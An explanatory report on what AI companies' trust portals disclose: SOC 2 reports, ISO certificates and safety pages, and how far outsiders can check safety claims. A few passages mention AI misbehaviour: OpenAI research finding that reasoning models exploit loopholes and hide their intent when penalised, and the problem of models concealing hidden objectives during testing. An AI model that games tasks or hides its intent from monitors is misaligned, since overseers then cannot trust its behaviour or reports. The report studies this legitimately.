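# What AI companies' trust centers disclose about model safety, and how much of it outsiders can check

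## What a trust center is, and what it takes to check a safety claim

A trust center, or trust portal, is a web page where a company gathers audit reports, certificates, policies and answers to security questions for its customers and their reviewers. A firm considering software that will handle its data can use the page to check whether the seller protects data properly. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run trust centers, but their customers have the added concern of what the model itself might do. Trust centers existed before that concern arose, which explains much of what they contain.

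### From outage page to sales tool

Salesforce.com, which sells customer-management software over the internet, created an early page of this kind after repeated outages between December 2005 and February 2006. After one of them, an 81-minute disruption, chief executive Marc Benioff promised a public page called Trust.Salesforce.com with performance statistics, as Computerwoche's *Salesforce.com service hiccups again* reported. *How Salesforce Built the Fort Knox of Data Security* (Brandall, 2017) reports that the company claims it as the world's first system status page. Benioff could hardly have kept the outages quiet. In his memoir, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Play #56*, he recalls that a competitor had signed up for a free trial to notice when the service was down and tell the press.

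Any customer could check whether the new status page was accurate by trying to log in. On April 6, 2006, users got an error message, but the page showed no problem until 12:49 a.m. Pacific time, according to CIO Insight's *Salesforce.com Suffers Additional Outages*.

Later trust centers grew out of the security questionnaire. Before signing a contract, a business customer sends the vendor a long list of questions, such as who can open customer records and whether employees sign confidentiality agreements. The next customer sends a similar list, and the vendor's staff answer it all again. To reduce this repetition, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security practices for cloud computing, introduced a public registry in 2011 where providers could post their answers to a standard set of more than 140 questions. The Alliance promised buyers and sellers a much faster purchase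 in *Learn About the CSA STAR Registry* (2011). Only three providers joined in the first six months. By August 2012 there were a dozen, including Amazon, Microsoft and Box, according to InfoQ's *Amazon Registers AWS with CSA STAR* (2012).

Posting questionnaire answers saved work, but buyers still depended just as much on the vendor's honesty. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) acknowledges that buyers have to take vendors at their word, and cites reports that only 34% of risk professionals believe the answers.

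Specialist firms then turned the page of answers into a product. SafeBase, founded in 2020, and Vanta both host trust centers for other companies, and Vanta's software also drafts questionnaire answers for the vendor's staff to approve, according to BetaNews' *New solution helps enterprises demonstrate security and compliance*. Trust centers usually have two layers. Intellyx's *SafeBase* (2024) describes basic information that anyone can read and detailed documents behind a login, which the vendor shares with prospective buyers who are vetting it. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Building a Comprehensive Trust Center*, typical contents include completed questionnaires, network diagrams, a list of the other companies that handle customer data, and summaries of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

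In February 2025 the compliance-software company Drata agreed to buy SafeBase for about $250 million, as Dark Reading's *Drata Acquires SafeBase to Strengthen GRC Portfolio* reported. Drata (2025) said more than 1,000 organizations, including OpenAI, had used SafeBase's trust center pages, and credited the pages with about $15 billion in "security-enabled revenue". The revenue figure comes from the seller and is probably generous, but it shows that Drata measures a trust center's success by sales.

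OpenAI's portal dates from 2023. In June of that year, *OpenAI Adds a Security Portal* (Losey, 2023) quoted its opening promise of an "unwavering commitment to data security, privacy, and compliance." The aim had changed little by November 9, 2026, when the welcome text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* still offered customers confidence in "our ability to protect your data".

### Information security and model safety

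Information security protects data and systems from theft, tampering and loss of service, whereas model safety concerns whether a model's own behavior and capabilities could cause harm.

A company can have good information security and still run a dangerous model. Suppose it encrypts every customer record, logs each time an employee opens one, and has never lost a file, but its chatbot gives working instructions for making a nerve agent to a stranger who asks. It is also possible for a chatbot to refuse every such request while a thief copies all its conversations from the company's servers.

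Sources define the boundary between safety and security differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates them by intent, treating unintended failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. By that definition, a user who tricks the chatbot into revealing the recipe has caused a security problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes deeper outside audits of AI companies, counts both misuse and accidents as safety problems and uses "security" for the protection of the AI system, its infrastructure and its users' data. This second definition is more useful for reading a trust center, because a buyer needs to know whether a piece of evidence is about that protection or about what the model will do.

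Security and safety overlap in places. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards, which turns a security failure into a safety problem. But strong security is not evidence that a model behaves safely. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security audits as mature and widely adopted, and the assessment of risks specific to AI as far less developed.

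Most of the evidence comes in six kinds of document:

- A **SOC 2 report** is an accountant's report on whether a company's controls over data and systems meet set criteria.
- An **ISO certificate** records that a company's way of managing something conforms to an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI work (Anthropic lists both among its credentials).
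- A **system card**, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards.
- A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.
- An **outside assessment** is the work of an organization independent of the developer, which tests the model or inspects the company's practices.
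- A **security advisory** is a public notice that names a software flaw, the affected versions, the severity and the fix.

### Five questions to put to a claim

Any of these documents may contain the claim "our model is safe", or something close to it. How well an outsider can check that claim depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the claim name a specific model, version and date?
2. Could an observation show it to be false?
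3. Who can see the evidence?
4. Did someone independent produce the evidence, or repeat it?
5. What happens if the claim is false?

The version and date matter because AI products change while their names stay the same. Brundage and colleagues report that providers update models during evaluations, and that some swap in weaker versions without notice when their servers are overloaded. A conclusion that was right when the auditor wrote it can mislead within days or weeks. Anthropic writes in its *Voluntary Commitments* that before releasing new models "we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks." That sentence names no model, date or test, though Anthropic's system cards are much more specific. By contrast, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, 2026, has a table showing which products fall within the scope of a SOC 2 report and two ISO standards. Each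 entry is specific enough to be right or wrong, but the table covers security and privacy controls rather than model safety.

A claim can be refuted only if it rules something out. "Thorough" rules out very little, because the company decides what counts as thorough. Outsiders so far have mostly measured models and seldom verified particular claims. Brundage and colleagues say this is partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify, and what they publish about how well their safeguards work is often vague.

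How well outsiders can check a claim depends on who can see the evidence. In 2026 the *Trust Center* of AlertMedia, an ordinary software company, offered the company's SOC 2 report only to authorized readers under a confidentiality agreement, so a customer who found a weakness in the report would have had to keep quiet about it. The same page carried a public notice about two software flaws, each listed with its CVE identifier, a unique public number for that flaw. AlertMedia stated that neither flaw affected it because its platform does not use the programming language PHP. An outsider who found PHP running on the platform could have refuted that in public.

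Independence matters because a company gains from a good result. One safeguard is certification. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set beforehand. Another safeguard is letting outsiders rerun the company's own test. If they can get the same result, it matters less that the company ran the test first.

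The consequences of making a false claim also matter. Salesforce's outages brought it bad press and annoyed its customers. If a false claim has no consequences, a careless developer can publish the same assurances as a careful one without spending the money to meet them. Brundage and colleagues see this danger in the market for advanced AI. NTIA thinks companies should be responsible, for as long as their systems are in use, for proving that the systems perform as claimed.

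### Four grades of checkability

How checkable a claim is depends on two of the five answers: whether any observation could refute it, and who could make that observation.

| Grade | Who can test the claim |
|---|---|
| Publicly checkable | Anyone, with public documents or ordinary access to the product |
| Checkable under agreement | Customers and others who accept confidentiality terms |
| Checkable only by an appointed assessor | A party that the company or a regulator lets in |
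| Not checkable | Nobody outside the company |

A missing version or date lowers the grade indirectly, because nobody can refute a statement about a model they cannot identify. Independence and consequences do not affect the grade, but they do affect how much readers should believe a claim they have not checked themselves. Grades apply to individual claims, and one system card can contain claims of every grade.

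AlertMedia's SOC 2 report is an example of evidence that outsiders can check under an agreement. Three sentences about an imaginary chatbot, Heron, illustrate the other grades.

*"Heron 3.2, as released on March 4, 2026, refuses at least 95 of the 100 requests in our published test set."* This claim is publicly checkable, at least while the company keeps that version available, because anyone with an account can send the 100 requests and count the refusals. If Heron answers six or more, the claim is false.

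*"In May 2026 Heron 3.2, with its safeguards switched off, got fewer than 20% of the questions in our confidential biology test right."* This claim is as precise as the one about refusals, but the public has no access to the test or to the version without safeguards. An assessor could rerun the test in an afternoon if the company provided both. If the company never appoints an assessor, no outsider can check the claim.

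The claim "We test every Heron model thoroughly before release and take all reasonable precautions" is not checkable, because even a disaster would not refute it. If Heron helped somebody build a weapon a week after release, the company could reply that its testing was thorough, its precautions were reasonable, and no precaution is perfect. If the company had instead written that two named laboratories each spent 100 hours attacking Heron 3.2 before March 4, a reporter could call the laboratories and ask whether that was true.

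### Fragile assurance

A claim can pass this test and still be overstated. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if it goes further than the structure of its evidence supports.

The first condition largely overlaps with the four grades, but the second adds to them. Suppose the makers of Heron put their refusal result on their trust center under the heading "Heron does not help criminals". The number is publicly checkable, because anyone can repeat the test and confirm the 95 refusals. But the heading is fragile, because a hundred requests, each in a single wording, cannot support a claim about everything any criminal might ask.

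Seth and Sankarapu are most concerned with claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. These are hard to check because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They consider behavioral tests sufficient for more limited claims, such as a bound on measured bias or the presence of some capability. They write that "Fragility is not falsehood," meaning that a fragile claim may be true and useful. They do not accuse anyone of fraud, but they object that people routinely treat fragile claims as better supported than they are.

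The same goes for claims that nobody outside the company can check. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and point out that developers already withhold particulars of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons, since publishing them could help an attacker. A developer may therefore have tested its model carefully, found it safe, and be right to withhold the results. If no assessor has seen them either, its claim gets the same grade as one from a developer that tested nothing, and a customer comparing the two trust centers cannot tell which developer did the testing.

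## What AI vendors' trust portals contain

AI companies' trust portals contain much the same documents as those of other software companies, mainly accountants' reports, certificates and lists of security controls. Very little in them is about how a model behaves. OpenAI's portal, one of the fuller ones, is a good example.

### OpenAI's portal

On November 16, 2026, the newest document on OpenAI's portal was a SOC 2 report for July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. According to OpenAI, it covers controls over security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. An earlier report covers the preceding six months. Customers need a portal account to read either report. Anyone can view the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

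OpenAI also reports compliance with PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, but only for the parts of ChatGPT that help process payments to merchants. Its bug bounty program pays outsiders who find security flaws, with larger rewards for more serious ones, and offers legal protection to people who test in good faith. On June 10, 2026, StackPosture, a site that records vendors' certifications, found further items on the portal, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a self-assessment questionnaire, and entries for the programs through which the US government and the state of Texas approve cloud services.

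The portal also lists five updates. Four concern audits and certificates, and OpenAI filed them under "Compliance". The fifth, filed under "General", links to a research post called *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* and is the only item on the page about model behavior.

The notice summarizes the research in three sentences. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, exploit loopholes when they get the chance. A second model can catch them by reading this written thinking. Penalizing the "bad thoughts" does not stop most of the misbehavior, and it makes the models hide their intent. The research is useful, and the notice is candid for a page meant to reassure customers, but it gives no model name, version or rate. A customer about to license ChatGPT Enterprise therefore cannot learn from it how often that product's model exploits loopholes.

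### The same documents elsewhere

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had a longer page on October 26, 2026. It listed certificates, the results of two penetration tests, and nearly 50 controls, including annual backup tests, an organizational chart, employee performance reviews and cybersecurity insurance. None of the controls required anyone to test a Cohere model's outputs. The closest item to such a requirement was a set of answers about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns a developer's legal position more than any particular model.

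Amazon Web Services (AWS) had less on its page. On July 31, 2026, the AWS Trust Center consisted of six headings: security, compliance, data protection and privacy, operational visibility, incident reporting, and legal agreements. In a July 2024 copy of its trust center, Google Cloud likewise promised "security, compliance, and privacy".

The pattern also holds for companies that work with models made by others. Holistic AI sells software for governing AI systems and trains no models of its own. On August 18, 2026, its trust center listed the titles of 39 documents, including an encryption policy, a disaster recovery plan and a form for new employees to acknowledge company policies. No title refers to a model's behavior, although the company's business is assessing AI. Modular, whose platform runs customers' models, has a SOC 2 report for 2025, answers to frequently asked questions and a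 list of subprocessors, the other companies that may handle customer data. Salesforce's compliance site has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for its AI platform, its Agentforce product and Slack AI, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. The site also has a report on security, availability and confidentiality controls for Agentforce, listed in Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report*.

The portals are probably similar partly because many vendors rent them from the same few suppliers, which provide standard sections for vendors to fill in. OpenAI rents its portal from SafeBase, and Anthropic and Mistral rent theirs from Vanta.

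### What visitors can open

Vendors differ in how much they disclose without a login. Cohere asks for a signed confidentiality agreement before it releases its SOC 2 report. Mistral, the French developer, provides its compliance reports on request. Its code of conduct can be downloaded, as Mistral's *Do you have a Code of Conduct?* explains. Outsiders must request even the scope and expiry date of its ISO 27001 certificate, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a profile last checked on May 14, 2026.

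xAI, the developer of Grok, is stricter still. xAI's *Security*, updated on May 9, 2026, refers customers to its trust center only if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can find some of the same information elsewhere. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry added a security questionnaire that xAI had filled in about Grok, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows.

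Microsoft divides its material between a public Trust Center and a Service Trust Portal for audit documents. Microsoft says customers must log in and accept a confidentiality agreement to open some of them. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, the portal holds the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other programs.

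Holistic AI justifies the secrecy by saying that a detailed account of how a company secures its systems would help an attacker as much as a customer. That is a good reason to withhold a penetration test, but a weaker one for withholding the full statement of what a certificate covers. Holistic AI also keeps that statement under agreement, even though it writes that "A certification is only as meaningful as its scope".

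Subprocessor lists are often public, and outsiders do check them. StackPosture's *Anthropic* counted 18 companies on Anthropic's list on June 10, 2026. By July 9 there were 20, according to captures by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. The two additions were Persona and Yoti, which verify users' identities. An outsider could spot the change within a month because the list consists of names. A portal could list the model versions in use the same way.

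The table lists each portal's contents and the date of the description. "None seen" means the description comes from an older copy, a partial copy or another site, so it may omit a relevant item.

| Vendor | As of | Items listed | Access | Items on model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nov. 16, 2026 | SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates, payment-card compliance, bug bounty, research link | ISO 27001 certificate public; SOC 2 reports need an account | 1 (link to a research post) |
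| Anthropic | June–July 2026 | SOC 2 report, ISO certificates, subprocessors, compliance framework | Framework and subprocessors public; SOC 2 report under agreement | 1 (framework for model risks) |
| Google Cloud | July 2024 | Statements on security, compliance and privacy | Public | None seen |
| Microsoft | 2024–2026 | Product pages, certificates, audit reports | Partly public; some documents under agreement | None seen |
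| AWS | July 31, 2026 | Six headings on security, compliance and privacy | Public | None |
| Meta | Not examined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | May 9, 2026 | Certifications, data governance | Under agreement | Unknown |
| Mistral | May 14, 2026 | SOC 2 report, ISO certificates, subprocessors, code of conduct | Reports on request; subprocessors public | None seen |
| Cohere | Oct. 26, 2026 | SOC 2 report, certificates, penetration tests, controls, subprocessors | List public; SOC 2 report under agreement | None |
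| Holistic AI | Aug. 18, 2026 | 39 documents, controls, subprocessors | Titles public; nearly all documents under agreement | None |
| Modular | Undated | SOC 2 report, FAQs, subprocessors | List public | None seen |
| Salesforce | March 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001 entry, SOC 3 report | Listed for download | None seen |

Two items in the table concern model behavior: OpenAI's link and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published the framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. The framework describes how the company assesses dangers such as help with biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system and loss of control. It is a policy for testing models and does not include the results.

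The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover how a company manages its AI work and don't include how often any model gives a dangerous answer. A more generous count could still include them, since they are about AI.

### Where the safety pages are

Some of these companies publish far more about model safety on other pages than a customer would guess from their portals. How easily a customer finds those pages depends on where they start looking.

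As of October 12, 2026, OpenAI's main security page, *Security & privacy*, links to the trust portal for security controls and, further down, to a separate page on the company's "approach to model safety". A customer who goes straight to the portal misses the second link. Neither page mentions the Safety Evaluations Hub, where OpenAI publishes test results for its models, so a customer would have to know about it already or search for it.

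Anthropic's equivalent is its Transparency Hub. In the version updated on July 23, 2026, Anthropic describes its system cards, its safety policies and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It also names outside organizations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute. The hub refers readers to the trust center for compliance documents. According to ConductAtlas, the trust center's tabs in July 2026 were Overview, Resources, Subprocessors, FAQ and Updates, names that would not lead a customer to expect a system card.

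Microsoft's documentation page on ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the company's Responsible AI Transparency Report and a note on Copilot's capabilities and limitations, and directs readers to the Service Trust Portal for the certificate. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024), which announced Google's own certificate, recommended the company's Secure AI Framework and a tool customers can use to assess their own risks, but did not mention its responsible AI report.

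These vendors could, with almost no effort, link to the latest system card beside the SOC 2 report. Until they do, a security reviewer can complete the review without learning that the safety tests exist.

### Ten sentences from vendors' pages

The wording on these pages matters as much as the list of documents. Vendors mix facts about documents, facts about their own controls, measurements of models, promises, and statements of values, often within one paragraph. The ten sentences below, taken from portals and the pages around them, show the range of these statements but not how common each kind is.

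Two statements are about documents or assessments. "Cohere undergoes an annual SOC 2 Type II audit" is checkable under agreement, because a customer who signs Cohere's terms can ask for the report and check its date. Microsoft writes of the safeguards in Copilot, "EY validated the technical robustness of these layered safeguards." A reporter could ask EY, the accounting and consulting firm, whether it did the work. The result is harder to check, because Microsoft's sentence doesn't include a pass mark or any attack that the safeguards resisted. In a case study, EY describes itself as a "long-time adviser and alliance partner" of Microsoft, hired both to evaluate the company's practices and to help improve them.

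The next two, from Cohere's list, describe controls. The public can largely check the first, "Service data transmitted over the internet is encrypted-in-transit", because any user can inspect their own connection. The second, "Development, staging, and production environments are segregated", means that programmers try out new code away from the systems that serve customers. Only an appointed assessor could confirm this, because the check requires access to Cohere's internal systems.

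Only one of the ten is a finding about models, and it comes from OpenAI's notice about its research: "Frontier reasoning models exploit loopholes when given the chance." Anyone with access to such a model can give it a task with a loophole and see whether it exploits it. But the sentence does not name the models or give a rate, so one model that ignored the loophole would not refute it. It is much vaguer than the claim that Heron 3.2 refuses at least 95 of 100 published requests.

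xAI makes two promises to business customers. The first is "xAI never trains on your API inputs or outputs without your explicit permission." A suspicious customer could put an invented phrase in its requests and see whether a later version of Grok repeats it. A repetition would be strong evidence against xAI, though silence would show very little, and only an assessor with access to the training data could settle the matter. The second promise concerns stored requests: "This data is automatically deleted after 30 days." This too needs an assessor, who could look for a request from day 31.

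The last three are statements of values:

- "Cohere prioritizes your data's confidentiality, integrity, and availability."
- "Trust and security are our top priority", from Contextual AI, which sells an AI platform to businesses.
- "As AI models become more powerful, they require stronger protections", from Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

These three statements are marketing in the sense that no disaster would prove them false, just as none would disprove the promise to test every Heron model thoroughly. Contextual AI could spend ten times as much on sales as on security and still call security its top priority, since it does not say how it ranks priorities. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, says on the AWS page that secure and excellent service "will forever remain" the top priority, but he gives no way to test that claim either.

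Anthropic's opening sentence is a little different. It expresses a view about AI in general that is probably correct, and its only problem is that it gives no information about Claude. It mainly introduces the policy that follows on the hub, under which Anthropic adds safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. An outsider can argue with the content of that policy.

A vendor could easily turn a stated value into a checkable claim. Contextual AI, for example, writes that its measures "exceed industry standards". A customer could check this if the company named the standards and said by how much its measures exceed them.

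### Are the portals only for procurement?

Vendors built trust portals for procurement, the process by which a company chooses and approves its suppliers, and do not claim that the portals certify how a model behaves. They can reasonably argue that a SOC 2 report should not be faulted for leaving out biological weapons, a subject it was never meant to cover.

The portals' own text mostly supports this. Cohere describes its page as information on data management, security and compliance, and OpenAI's has the prompt "Start your security review". The work behind the pages is also consistent with it. Anthropic's job advertisement *Customer Trust Lead* sought someone to introduce AI-powered questionnaire platforms and "dramatically improve response times". In its compliance FAQ, AWS refers customers who have to fill in questionnaires to its lists of audited services and subprocessors.

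Some vendors also state the limits of their certification. Microsoft says customers can use Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certification in their own assessments but must hire an assessor to examine their own organization and how they have set up Copilot. Holistic AI stated on its page in August 2026 that it had not yet been through its ISO/IEC 42001 audit, explaining, "We would rather tell you where we actually are".

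The defense is much weaker when vendors advertise the certificates. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had achieved "ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI" and wrote that the certificate "underscores our commitment to AI safety and responsible development" (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement's list of key elements of the certified framework includes "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended", which is about model behavior. Anthropic hoped the certificate would reassure "our partners and the public", a wider audience than the people who handle procurement questionnaires. The announcement then sends readers to the trust center to see the certificate.

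Anthropic's central claim about the certificate is narrower than its headline. The company writes that the certificate independently validates that it has put in place a framework for identifying and reducing risks. This is a claim about management, and Anthropic does not say that Claude passed a safety test. But a reader who sees "responsible AI", "AI safety" and "independent validation" together could easily conclude that somebody independent had found the model safe. In Seth and Sankarapu's terms, this is fragile assurance, because the announcement suggests more than its evidence supports. The Transparency Hub encourages the same reading by listing external certifications among the ways to assess catastrophic and other risks, alongside red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

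Google's wording is harder to defend. Manfra, then head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, wrote that the certificate gives customers further assurance that its AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations." But Google earned the certificate for its AI management system, not for the services themselves. Google also says in the headline that its "commitment" to responsible AI is now certified, which is odd because a commitment is a statement about the future.

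Other vendors use similar language. Cohere (2025) presented its two ISO certificates as a sign of its commitment to the "highest global standards in cybersecurity and responsible AI". Microsoft's Om_Vaiti (2025) called a related certification "a major milestone in responsible AI" in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*.

The press can exaggerate such claims further. When an auditor renewed Copilot's certificate in 2026, Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* put "Zero findings" in its headline. The article explains that the certification evaluates a management system, including governance, data management and human oversight. Someone who read only the headline might think the auditor had tested whether Copilot could be made to misbehave and found no problems.

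The first lines of Anthropic's trust center also go beyond procurement, describing a company whose mission is "ensuring the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI", as quoted by tencentshill in *Anthropic Launches Trust Center for AI Safety and Transparency*. That title presents the page as being about AI safety, though most of its documents are about security.

The defense that trust portals are meant for purchasing departments works for most of what is on them, but it fails for much of the publicity around them. A vendor that has told the public a certificate shows its commitment to AI safety cannot then tell critics that the certificate was only meant for purchasing departments. One sentence on each portal would remove most of the confusion: "These documents cover our security and management practices, and do not show how our models behave." The OpenAI, Cohere and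 AWS pages had no such sentence on the dates given in the table.

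## What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates attest

Outside professionals issue the SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates on vendors' portals under published rules, and these documents can be good evidence about how a company runs its systems. But the company decides much of what the reviewers examine, and neither the SOC 2 criteria nor the ISO standards set a minimum standard for a model's answers.

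### How a SOC 2 examination works

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports date from 2011 and use criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. State law requires a licensed CPA to do the work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 compliant", but accountants give an opinion in these examinations and never use the word "compliance", as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out.

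The company's managers first write a description of the system behind a particular service, covering its infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures, and decide what falls outside that system. Every report covers security, and the managers choose which of four other categories the accountant will consider: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity concerns whether the system handles data completely, accurately and on time.

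Each category has its own fairly general criteria. One security criterion, for instance, is that the company removes people's login credentials when they should no longer have access. The managers list the controls they rely on to meet each criterion, such as a checklist for departing employees or a review of all accounts every three months. They sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are good enough. The accountant, whom the company hires and pays, judges whether the assertion is correct.

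Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary chatbot, states that it cuts off departing employees' access within three days. During the year, 200 people leave. The accountant gets the list of leavers, picks 25 names, and compares each person's last day with the date their account closed. If one account stayed open for two weeks, the accountant records an exception.

Sampling of this kind catches widespread failures but can miss occasional ones. If ten of the 200 leavers kept their access too long, there is about a one-in-four chance that the sample includes none of them. A careless accountant may not sample at all. The Journal of Accountancy article warns that rushed reports can rely too heavily on inquiry, meaning the accountant asks the client and accepts the answer.

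At the end, the accountant gives an opinion. A clean ("unqualified") opinion means that the description and controls were sound in all material respects. A qualified opinion excludes some part from that judgment, and an adverse opinion means that the problems are serious and widespread. An accountant who could not get enough evidence declines to give an opinion. The opinion often stays clean despite a few lapses, so a customer who reads only the opinion may miss a problem such as an account that stayed open for two weeks.

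There are two types of SOC 2 report, and a public summary called SOC 3:

| Report | What the accountant gives an opinion on | Time covered | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether the description is accurate and the controls are well designed | One date | Customers and others who know the system |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, plus whether the controls worked | A period, often three to twelve months | Customers and others who know the system |
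| SOC 3 | Whether the controls worked, with no list of tests and results | A period | Anyone |

For a Type 1 report on Heron's maker, the accountant would read the procedure for departing employees and judge whether it would work if people followed it. The accountant would compare the 25 names only for a Type 2 report, which is therefore much stronger evidence. OpenAI's latest report covers a full year, which is at the long end of the usual range. Anyone can read a SOC 3 report, unlike a confidential SOC 2 report, but it leaves out the test results that a reader would need to question the accountant's opinion.

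### METR's report as an example

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has put its SOC 2 report online, so anyone can see what such a document contains. *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report by the accounting firm Insight Assurance on METR's Production Inspect Action Platform, the software on which METR runs its tests. Among SOC 2 reports, this one would be a likely place to find information about how models behave.

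The title page of METR's report says it covers the "Design of Its Controls Relevant to Security as of August 1, 2025". METR chose only the security category. The auditor signed the report on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after the August 1 date.

METR's managers defined the system to be audited. They included the servers that run the tests, the stored results and the tools that manage passwords and alerts, but excluded the environments where developers try out new code. The auditor also excluded AWS, which hosts the platform: "Our examination did not include the services provided by the subservice organization". METR relies on AWS to guard the data centers and destroy old equipment, and says it reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year. A customer who wanted to check AWS's controls as well would have to read that report too.

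The auditor, Insight Assurance, gave a clean opinion that METR's controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". It did not test whether they did. That is normal for a Type 1 report, so the report contains no samples and no exceptions.

Only a few sentences concern AI models. In the description, METR's managers write that the organization develops methods "to assess catastrophic risks stemming from AI systems' autonomous capabilities". They also write that the platform processes test results "to deliver comprehensive model capability assessments". This second sentence comes closest to a statement about model behavior, but it names no model and gives no result.

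In the other relevant passage, a table of data types, METR lists the performance, identity and even existence of unreleased models among the sensitive information it must keep secret for its partners. In this report, a model's performance is therefore information to protect from outsiders. This is reasonable in a security audit, since a developer would not give METR early access to a model if the results might leak.

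The last part of the report matches METR's controls to 33 security criteria. It has about 140 entries, many of them repeats (the annual risk assessment appears under six criteria), and none mentions an AI model. METR checks the backgrounds of new employees, reviews access every quarter, encrypts sensitive data and tests its incident response plan. It also has an organizational chart, annual performance reviews and cybersecurity insurance, all of which are also on Cohere's list.

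The report does not even cover the accuracy of METR's own tests. A mistake in the scoring software could make a dangerous model look harmless while every password and firewall worked. The relevant category for such a mistake is processing integrity, which METR did not select. Nothing suggests that METR was avoiding scrutiny, since many companies choose security alone and METR's partners probably worry most about leaks.

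The report also has a paragraph restricting its use to METR's management, users, business partners, regulators and a few other groups, and the auditor adds that nobody else should use it. METR published it anyway, which suggests that the restriction is a weaker reason for secrecy than a reader of vendors' portals might assume. The restriction exists because uninformed readers could misunderstand the report, so a restricted report doesn't necessarily contain anything dangerous to reveal.

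### Proposed criteria for AI

The AICPA has proposed changes that would bring AI into SOC 2. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft criteria add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (tricking a model through what it reads), data poisoning (corrupting the material it learns from), training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though accountants may adopt them earlier.

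The change would be useful but limited. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that points of focus are suggestions for meeting a criterion, and that a company's controls need not address every one. A company that did adopt a control on model monitoring might promise that its staff review a sample of the model's answers each month, and the accountant could confirm that the reviews took place. But unless the control set a limit on dangerous answers, the accountant could give a clean opinion whether the staff had found ten or none.

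In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed an update to the criteria for describing a company's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This could matter just as much to AI customers, because the description determines what the accountant examines. It would help customers a lot if companies had to list the models a system uses and their versions.

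The accountants' body AICPA and the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are also preparing a separate certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. AIUC launched its own standard, AIUC-1, in 2025, with more than 50 controls. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writes that it covers risks outside existing certifications, such as an AI agent taking unauthorized actions. The creation of a separate product for these risks suggests that SOC 2 does not yet address them.

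### What an ISO certificate attests

An ISO certificate on a trust portal usually refers to a management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 (published in December 2023). These standards specify how an organization should manage some part of its work, but let it set many of its own targets.

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company must adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for carrying it out, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and how those systems could affect individuals and society. It must then decide how to deal with the risks, run internal audits of its performance, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. A company that follows these requirements seriously is more likely to notice a dangerous model than one with no process.

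The standard has an annex of 38 reference controls covering subjects such as data quality, the life cycle of an AI system and information for users. The company compares its own controls with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has adopted and why it included or left out each one. Two certified companies can therefore have different controls. The certificate briefly describes its scope, but the company generally keeps the statement of applicability private, so the public can't see which controls it left out.

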